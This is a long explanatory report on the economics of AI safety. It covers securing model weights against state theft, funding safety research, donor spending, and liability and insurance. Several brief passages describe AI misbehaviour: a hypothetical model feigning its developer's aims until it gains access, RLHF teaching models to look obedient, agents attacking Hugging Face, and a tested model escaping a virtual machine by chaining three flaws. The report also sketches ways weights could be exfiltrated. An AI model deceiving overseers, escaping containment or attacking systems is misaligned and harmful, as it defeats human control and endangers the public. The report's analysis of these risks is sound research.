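Ladish's rough guess was that level 5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. Brundage thinks slower work is a bigger drawback than the expense. Restricting access to the weights limits what some employees can contribute, and when teams cannot share what they know, fewer people look at each problem. Annoyed researchers may leave for a less strict competitor. Requiring security clearances for everyone, as a weapons programme might, would exclude many of the foreign citizens American developers depend on.

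Most of the measures would cause little disruption on their own, but adopting all of them at once would cause a lot. Brundage argues that a company only a few months ahead of its closest competitor could not accept anything that slowed its research by half. Strict rules would also slow safety research, because the people who test whether the newest models behave well need access to them.

The companies' fear of delay explains the gap better than a shortage of money does. The same fear leads teams to cut corners in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

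Anthropic has tried to measure the loss of productivity by building a small imitation of its research environment under extreme security. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old targets, shows that the company planned to finish a first analysis by 15 May 2026. It postponed the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements, which it judged would do more for safety. That may well have been the right choice, but it shows how near-term work can displace preparation for the strongest attackers.

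At the time of the delay, Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had run some of its work in prototype environments and planned to start running models for users from isolated environments soon. It had done little on the matching physical security, and its update gave no figure for lost productivity.

A developer has to decide on level 5 protection before it has a model worth stealing. Ladish cites RAND's suggestion that some of the research for level 5 might take as long as five years. The developer also has to plan buildings and order hardware long before using them, and a finished data centre is much harder to change. To have even the option of level 5 protection in 2028 or 2029, it would have to start now.

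### Why Brundage thinks the problem is solvable

Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that a company cannot protect everything it knows. An employee can memorise an idea for a better training method and pass it on in a sentence. Weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes. If the data centre's equipment limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, giving the defenders far longer to notice.

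A limit of one megabyte a second on outgoing data leaves room for roughly 150,000 words of answers each second, so a strict limit need not stop people from using the model. But a busy service would need a higher limit, and an attacker might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic. The limit therefore has to be combined with checks on what kind of data leaves.

Very few people need direct access to the weights. Customers use models through an interface, and most researchers inside the company could work in a similar way. Brundage imagines a data centre where several people must approve any removal of weights. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, guards would protect the building, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in. The company could apply the strictest protections to a few models and leave the rest easier to use.

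He gives two examples of security that has worked. Governments have kept nuclear weapons both ready for use and out of terrorists' hands, and companies protect the secret keys that make online payments trustworthy. The nuclear example shows that strong protection is possible, but governments paid billions of dollars for it and didn't have to worry about a competitor launching a product first. The keys are a better example of private provision, because a company whose whole business depends on trust in its key has a strong reason to guard it. But a key is much easier to protect than a model that has to serve millions of people.

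Brundage mainly proposes sharing the cost of protecting model weights. Published research could make protection cheaper for everyone than if each developer had to invent its own. His two priorities are confidential computing, in which the chip shields data even while processing it, and free, well-documented software that lets staff use and adapt a model without being able to copy it. By his account, confidential computing did not yet work for the largest models. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for both priorities.

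Some of this cooperation has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a non-profit project that is drafting a standard and a technical roadmap with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip suppliers and national security leaders. A good standard would lower the cost of level 5, but a competitor that ignored it would still have an advantage.

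### Whether a company could get there alone

Ladish is more pessimistic about incentives than about technology. He thinks commercial motives might take companies to level 3, and a few to level 4, but not to level 5, because a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind those that didn't. Nevo makes the same argument.

Money would not solve the whole problem. A company needs attackers as skilled as a top state's to test whether it can withstand one, and Ladish believes governments employ the best attackers. Private testers also cannot legally do some of what a hostile state would, such as threatening a supplier's staff. Governments have more experience in screening employees for foreign spies, and hiring laws limit what companies can ask.

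He does not want governments to take over the job, however. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, and much of the best defensive talent works at technology companies. He also worries about a government having exclusive control of a very powerful technology. He prefers a partnership, although he has no detailed plan for one.

Brundage and Ladish disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think the technical problem is solvable and want public help, but they differ mainly in how much. Brundage hopes that cheaper tools will make strong protection affordable, while Ladish expects that companies would still underspend and so wants the government involved in the security itself. The record since 2024 favours Ladish so far, but the question remains open because the subsidised research that Brundage asked for has barely started.

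### Whether it is worth buying

Some people think the drawbacks of protecting against states outweigh the benefits. They argue that a developer gains nothing by slowing its research to secure its weights if a determined state will get in anyway. And if the purpose is to keep a lead over China, slower research can lose that lead just as theft can.

The second argument depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival and that perfect security would slow its research by a quarter. After a year, its lead would be three months. Without the security, it would still be six months ahead unless the rival stole the model, which would eliminate the lead. If only the average lead mattered, the security would be worth having when the chance of theft that year was above 50%. If the security slowed research by only a tenth, the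 break-even chance would fall to 20%. Brundage's plan to reduce the cost therefore affects whether protection is worthwhile.

A stolen model without safeguards could also help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even if the developer kept its lead. Counting that harm lowers the break-even chance further.

A rival can sometimes copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, which reduces the value of guarding the weights alone. In distillation, the rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint US government advisory, accuses six Chinese companies of doing this across millions of exchanges and says it has made their development significantly faster and cheaper. Brundage had answered the objection about distillation by saying that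 distilled copies were still weaker than the originals, but the advisory shows that a weaker copy can still be useful.

But developers are making distillation harder, for example by showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's August report observes that each such measure makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Developers that take these measures therefore have more reason to protect their weights.

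The case for protection is strongest for models that are more dangerous than anything the public can use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with models that companies run internally, such as versions without safeguards, and giving the riskiest of them at least level 4 protection. Fewer people use these models, so the delay from securing them should do less harm. Protection is hardest to justify for a model that a free alternative will match within months.

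### What would show that the gap had closed

A long period without reported thefts would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because states try to avoid detection and companies have reasons not to disclose thefts. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts weight theft as a critical safety incident. A reliable system for reporting such incidents would at least reveal the thefts that companies discover.

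Better evidence would come from assessors with access to a company's internal systems, which those behind the December ratings lacked, and from repeated attacks by testers with the skills of a state agency. The assessors and testers would need to find level 5 protection, or close to it, around the most dangerous models. The companies would also have to stop listing state programmes and sophisticated insiders as exceptions.

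Every developer with a model of that kind would have to pass, since a thief needs to steal only one. The market would deserve credit only if the companies had paid for the protection themselves before a law or government contract required it. If they reached level 5 only with public money and government testers, that would support Brundage's optimism about the technology and Ladish's doubts about the incentives.

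## Research that no one can sell

Weight security protects something a developer owns, but other safety and security work produces nothing its funder can sell or keep from rivals, so the funder needs another reason to pay for it.

Customers rarely pay for research on failures that have not yet appeared in any product. A future model might, for example, pretend to share its developer's aims until it had enough access to act on its own. Until such a model costs customers money, they have no reason to ask for a way to detect it.

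Methods that rivals can copy are public goods, so each company would rather let another pay for them. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, set up a safety research fund of just over $10 million. That was about a twentieth of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charitable funding platform, the fund has announced no grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

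Some people who need protection cannot afford it. Volunteers maintain much of the free, open-source software inside commercial products, and a small water utility may have old equipment and no security staff. AI makes it easier for attackers to find flaws in both the software and the utility's systems.

Companies do pay for some of this work. It can help them hire researchers who care about safety, improve their reputation or persuade politicians that new rules are unnecessary. But these benefits depend little on how much the work protects the public.

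### Whether companies would have done the work anyway

Donors and independent researchers want to fund or do work that would not have happened without them. Some of them argue that outsiders add little by working on problems with commercial value. A company that needs its agents to stop deleting files will pay its own staff to fix the problem. A donor who funds the same research mostly saves the company money, and would do more good by funding research that no company wants.

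The travel agencies in Tsoy's model only top up the safety data their provider gives them, and they would do the same with data from a charity. If they want 100 data points and a charity gives them 30, they collect the other 70 themselves, and their chatbots are no safer than without the gift. Only a gift of more than 100 data points would make the chatbots safer.

In the same model, the charity can avoid this problem by instead building a free tool that halves the cost of each data point. The agencies then want about 141 points (when β is 1), so they spend about 30% less than before and their chatbots are still safer. Outsiders can therefore improve safety even where companies have a commercial motive, provided that they make safety work cheaper instead of doing a share of it.

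Outside work can also add to what companies do because it is public. A university or charity will usually publish a useful finding for every developer to use, while a company may keep it to itself. A sceptical buyer will also trust an independent test of a model more than the developer's own.

The value of safety research also depends on when it is done. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. The model covers 18 months in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Under the starting plan, 50% of the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, so a discovery in the second month prevents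 more harm than the same discovery in the sixteenth.

Gan finds that the developer should do much of its extra safety research early, when customers lose least by giving up computing power. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts, but they support the view that bringing a discovery forward by a year is useful, even if a company would eventually have made it without outside help. The advantage of starting early could disappear if safety research became much more productive later, for instance because AI systems did most of it.

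Gan also asks where a developer should find the extra computing power. Slowing capability research delays the day when its chips become free to serve customers, so taking the power from customers sometimes does less harm, even to the customers themselves. If customers would get less than about 63.5% of the computing power once capability research ended, taking the extra power from capability research does less harm. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, and from those figures Gan concludes that the power should come from capability research. A developer in a close race has a strong reason to take it from customers instead, since it can more easily make them wait than delay its research.

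Work on today's products may also help make more dangerous systems safe. The people who make current models reliable gain experience that they will need later, and some of their methods may keep working. Commercial value can also be hard to predict. Nobody was selling reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. But RLHF trains a model on people's approval, which may teach a more capable model to look obedient without being so. Customers would pay the same for that model as for an obedient one until the difference showed. A donor deciding whether to fund a method should therefore ask how well it would work on a model that was trying to look obedient.

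### Whether safety work removes useful warnings

A second version of the argument is that visible failures alarm companies and governments, which then spend more on safety or pass stricter rules. Once failures become rare, the alarm fades and spending falls. On this view, a donor who pays to prevent a small failure also prevents the caution that would have followed it, so safety ends up roughly where it would have been without the donation.

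A more worrying form of the argument is that, at some level of capability, the first serious failure might be a catastrophe from which nobody could recover. Safety work that had prevented smaller failures before that point would then have done harm, because governments would have had less reason to act in time.

There is some evidence that incidents increase caution. Gordon and colleagues found that companies raised security spending sharply after a breach, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a company reacting to an incident may fix only the flaw that caused it, and a government may respond with a bad law. Incidents also harm people, and a researcher who withheld a fix so that an incident could serve as a warning could not control how severe it would be.

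Deliberate tests can provide warnings without anyone being harmed. Trail of Bits, an American security firm, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, the kind of isolated software environment companies use to contain agents. The model escaped three times, and on the last attempt it found three previously unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working attack. Anyone who fears a shortage of warnings has good reason to fund tests like this one and publish the results.

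The argument also does not apply to research that has no effect on how often products fail, such as methods for checking whether countries are keeping an AI treaty, or to political advocacy, which may determine whether an incident leads to a useful law. The concern about warnings is therefore most persuasive as a reason to choose some projects over others. It is a weaker reason to leave known faults in products, because it then depends on a chain of political reactions that nobody can predict.

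### What researchers publish

If commercial motives shape research, this should show in what company researchers publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search and then an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories:

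- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release, including addictive or manipulative products
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of it on models before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They split credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) dealt with any of these subjects. The table shows five of the eight subjects, with shares calculated from the published counts.

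| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Accuracy is the subject business customers are most likely to pay for, and it made up twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, and its share of companies' papers was about a third of its share of universities' papers. This fits the theory, though the counts are small.

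The 4% figure is a share of all generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety. The search was also narrow. For medicine it used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. Companies also leave some research unpublished, in part to protect themselves from lawsuits or competitors.

Commercial motives cannot explain the whole gap, because universities sell no AI models and still published only slightly more on these subjects. Academics may avoid them because they lack data. A company can see how millions of people use its product, while an outsider has to rely on news reports and a few collections of old conversations. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give accredited researchers access to records of how people use their products, with legal protection for both sides. They also think the influence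 of researchers who worry about human extinction has drawn attention away from harms that are already happening. If they are right, companies have published a good deal on distant risks, and the neglected work includes ordinary harms that nobody pays researchers to study.

### What companies give away

AI companies have also given some security work to the public. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security before it was generally available. The launch partners were Anthropic, the non-profit Linux Foundation and ten other large companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

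Most of the launch partners could easily have paid for the model, but helping them still protects the public because billions of people use their software. However, $100 million in credits costs Anthropic less than $100 million in cash would, and volunteers may need a person's time more than access to a model. Only the $4 million could pay for that time directly.

OpenAI started a programme in June 2026 that gives maintainers more of this help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that AI has made flaws easier to find, so maintainers receive more reports than they can check. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* says they are inundated with mostly useless AI-generated fixes. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, check each finding by hand and help write the repairs. Each selected project gets a full week of one engineer's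 time and six months of ChatGPT Pro. The first participants included the programming languages Python and Go and the data-transfer tool cURL.

In the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. By November 2026 the programme covered 72 codebases, with these results:

| Stage | Number of issues |
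|---|---|
| Found and reported | 2,055 |
| Repair written | 679 |
| Repair accepted by the project | 472 |
| Still waiting for a repair | 1,376 |

Maintainers praised the quality of the reports in comments that Trail of Bits published, and one said the engineers had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in code that had recently undergone a security audit. But two-thirds of the issues were still unfixed. AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws faster than the effort of fixing them. In one case, engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a lab for fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with unusual inputs until something breaks. This took them less than a day, and they estimated that it would have taken several weeks by hand.

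Both companies have business reasons to help, since their products depend on open-source software and a wave of AI-assisted attacks would damage their reputations. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue that these motives have limits. A company wants to limit its liability and bad publicity, which is a narrower aim than protecting a whole country.

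Ji and Lohn also point out that a repair protects nobody until someone installs it. A utility may have few staff and fragile equipment that must run continuously, so it cannot simply shut down to update its software. Someone has to test the repair on that equipment and be ready to restore service if it fails. OpenAI and Anthropic can make flaws cheaper to find for thousands of utilities at once, but each utility needs its own installation work. A company gets little publicity from the thousandth installation, although the people who depend on that utility need it as much as anyone.

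### What donors pay for

Charitable donors can fund work that has no commercial use at all, and they now spend far more than they once did. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, put spending on reducing AI risk that year at $10 million to $50 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Manifund's digest, which it last updated on 1 November 2026, gives these figures:

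| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | $138 million |
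| **Total** | **About $570 million** | **About $1.85 billion** |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Some funders give through others, so the table counts some money twice. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Even so, giving has clearly grown, and some of it goes to work that no company would buy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another for dangers such as models escaping from test environments.

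Much of this money depends on the industry whose risks it is meant to reduce. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of donations depended on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes charities preparing to expand. Anthropic had promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Reuters, *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares*, 2026). Neither that fund nor the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is reserved for AI safety.

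This dependence creates two problems. First, donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may hesitate to fund work that would lower those companies' value, such as a campaign for strict rules. Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient normally donates any shares it acquires by investing in AI companies to a malaria charity.

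The other problem is that a fall in AI share prices would cut many donors' budgets at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely such a crash is and suspects that individual donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to it. One commenter replied that safety funding might matter less in that case. That would be true if the crash came because AI had stopped improving. But prices could also fall because rivals were giving away equally capable models, and then the danger would remain, with less money to address it.

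### How much would be enough

Economists can estimate how much society should be willing to pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per person, which is $85,000 a year.

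Jones then asks what share of income, *s*, people should spend to reduce a single risk of extinction. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

The symbols have these meanings:

- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the risk that remains.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption.

Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the best share is also about 1.8%.

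The full model allows for diminishing returns. In its main case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations and finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case, where the risk is 1%, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth, by Jones's approximation. If the risk were 0.1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth.

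Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if that risk is as low as the more optimistic AI experts believe. This figure is even higher than Jones's, but it assumes the payment removes the risk completely, which no amount of research spending is certain to do. Jones's estimate is the better guide because it allows for spending that achieves little.

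One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion. The $1.85 billion that donors expected to give in 2026 is less than a hundredth of that. The donations don't include government grants or the developers' own safety research, but even if those came to twenty times as much, the total would be only about 0.13% of GDP. Such a total would still omit some of the cost of caution, because a developer that delays a release also gives up income. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 includes this kind of cost. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back their activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

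Actual spending therefore looks far too low unless the risk is very small or the money would achieve very little. Surveys of AI researchers give little reason to think the risk is very small, since the typical estimate of existential risk that Jones cites is 5% or 10%. There is much less evidence about how well spending works, which Jones had to assume. Money that only replaces what a company would have spent anyway does not reduce the risk.

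## Liability and insurance

Liability can make a developer pay for safety work that protects people who aren't its customers. Suppose a $5 million test would prevent $20 million of expected harm, but the developer skips it because only $2 million of that harm would fall on its customers. If courts made the developer compensate everyone its model hurt, the test would save it up to $20 million, and it would have a reason to run the test even if no official knew the test existed.

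Courts use two main liability rules for accidents. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care, meaning the care a court thinks they should have taken. Both rules depend on victims being able to find out who harmed them, prove it and collect the money.

### When liability works better than regulation

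The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that should decide between lawsuits and safety rules:

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than officials do.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.
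- **Chance of a suit.** The threat of liability is also too weak if victims may never sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after someone has been hurt, while inspectors must also check companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore afford to examine each case in more detail.

A frontier developer usually knows more than officials about its model's risks, since it built the model and holds the test results. Its advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because neither has seen one. After working inside Anthropic, METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A government may know more than a developer about some dangers, such as foreign hackers. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that a safety standard can help when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator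 understands. Liability cannot correct the underestimate, because companies respond only to the losses they expect.

Whether a developer could pay for an accident depends on how large the damage is. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists past disasters for comparison. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost tens of billions. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, could probably raise enough to cover losses of that size. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 19 times OpenAI's valuation. A valuation also reflects expected profits, so it would fall if the company's model had just caused a disaster.

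The chance of a lawsuit also varies with the type of harm. A business whose AI agent deletes its files knows which agent it was using, but a fraud victim may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone whose. Lawsuits often cost less to run than inspections, but this matters little for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that inspecting them all would cost very little compared with the harm they could do.

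Liability suits ordinary, traceable harms, while the case for rules is strongest for catastrophes. Shavell draws a similar line between everyday accidents and serious hazards to health or the environment. In Shavell's formal model, using both liability and rules is generally best. Officials cannot see how dangerous each company is, so they set one standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Adding liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed the standard, so officials can set it lower than they otherwise would. But if companies have too few assets at stake, or victims rarely sue, liability does not lead any company to exceed the standard.

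### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were a $30,000 one. In the formal model, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The symbols have these meanings:

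- p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more.
- q is the probability that victims sue successfully.
- h is the harm, and y is what the company owns. The company pays whichever is smaller.

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. As in the earlier Gordon and Loeb example, spending $10 million a year on precautions halves the risk, and spending $90 million cuts it to a tenth. The table shows how much the developer would spend under strict liability.

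| Developer's situation | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay for all the harm | $90 million | 0.10% |
| It has $10 billion, and victims always win | $22 million | 0.32% |
| It has $10 billion, and victims win half the time | $12 million | 0.45% |
| It has $1 billion, and victims always win | Nothing | 1.00% |

A developer that can pay for only a tenth of the harm from an accident does about a quarter of the safety work it should, which makes the accident three times as likely. The extra risk adds $216 million a year to expected harm, far more than the developer saves.

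Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. If courts set due care at $90 million in this example, a developer with more than $25 billion would find it cheaper to comply than to risk a judgment, even if it could pay only a quarter of the harm. The developer with $10 billion would still take the risk. Courts must also know what due care is, and nobody yet agrees on how much testing a frontier model needs.

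Voluntary insurance will not solve the problem. Nine-tenths of the developer's premium for full cover would go towards $90 billion of victims' losses that it could never have paid itself. With full cover and proper care, its costs would be $190 million a year, compared with $53 million if it stayed uninsured. Shavell shows that a company in this position never buys cover if it only wants to minimise its expected costs. A risk-averse company might, but only if it has enough assets to protect.

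A law could require companies to hold enough assets or to carry insurance. Shavell (2005) examines both remedies. An asset requirement would exclude a careful start-up with a useful product if it had too little money. Compulsory insurance would let the start-up operate if an insurer would cover it.

### What happened to oil drillers in Texas

Small oil and gas drillers in Texas could do more environmental damage than they could pay for. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring drillers to post a bond or buy similar cover, so that someone else would pay for the damage if they went bankrupt. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's lay summary of the research, insurers set premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects.

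From March 2002, the requirement applied to each firm when it renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had cover with that of firms still waiting to renew. For accidents and departures from the industry, he compared the periods before and after the change. The results below come from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

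| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% |
| Wells that departing firms abandoned without sealing, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down about 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells), per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

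Exits rose most among small firms, as the theory predicts. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production, so the improvement came partly from safer practices and partly from bad operators leaving.

A national trend cannot explain the whole decline, because blowouts in Texas still fell by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana for comparison. Texas made other rule changes around that time, but they were mostly procedural. The study is good evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm when firms would otherwise avoid paying for it.

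However, the law did not make drillers cover all their costs. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds, while plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost $37.9 billion. Companies can also sell a risk to a buyer with less to lose. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a four-state study that Boomhower co-wrote. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than unsold wells. Wells sold to small firms were especially unlikely to have been sealed.

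A large AI developer could similarly limit its liability by licensing a risky product to a small company that would go bankrupt if sued. Small companies that build on other firms' models are more like the Texas drillers than OpenAI is. Texas insurers also had years of accident records to consult, which nobody has for frontier AI.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to make them more careful. According to Trout, it can charge risky customers more, refuse to cover anyone who ignores a safety standard, inspect customers during the year, and reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. It can also pay for safety research and share the results with all its customers.

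Research is where an insurer could do the most to correct the market. A safety method that any rival can copy gives its inventor little advantage, but an insurer that covers the whole industry gains every time a customer uses it. Trout compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but receives nothing for doing so, while a company that insures the whole street benefits from every house that doesn't burn.

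Trout's examples go back to eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where fire insurers encouraged brick construction. American car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After the law made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. These cases show that insurers sometimes do the work of regulators, but not how much of the improvement came from insurance, because machines, medicine and laws were changing too.

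Moral hazard weakens a developer's incentive to prevent accidents, since a developer with full cover no longer pays for them. In the invented example, the result depends on how the insurer sets premiums. The figures are based on premiums equal to expected claims, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

| Cover for the $10 billion developer | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of an accident | Yearly premium |
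|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22 million | 0.32% | None |
| Full cover, priced by precautions | $90 million | 0.10% | $100 million |
| Full cover, same price whatever the precautions | Nothing | 1.00% | $1 billion |
| Losses above $10 billion only, same price whatever the precautions | $22 million | 0.32% | $285 million |

Full insurance gives the best result if the insurer can observe the developer's precautions and set the premium accordingly, and the worst if it can't. Insurers can limit the damage by making the developer bear the first part of any loss. If the developer still has to pay the first $10 billion, it takes as much care as it would without insurance. The policy then doesn't reduce safety, and the premium makes the developer pay for the risk it imposes on others, so the developer may drop a project that isn't worth the danger.

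### Whether AI insurers would repeat the cyber record

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to price risk poorly because cyber insurers did. They recall that the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts in 2012 to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and reward companies that adopted them. The market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so companies had little reason to expect that better security would lower their premiums.

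Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons for this failure. Companies hid many incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. Thorough technical inspections cost more than insurers competing for customers wanted to spend. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised and had to raise premiums steeply.

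Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI risk hard to assess. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers, and insurers will probably exclude or cap such losses. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require testing, audits and incident reports now instead of waiting for insurers to require them.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks a well-designed scheme could avoid the same result. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would gain from greater demand for AI insurance. Trout did the research before taking the job, and AIUC did not fund it.

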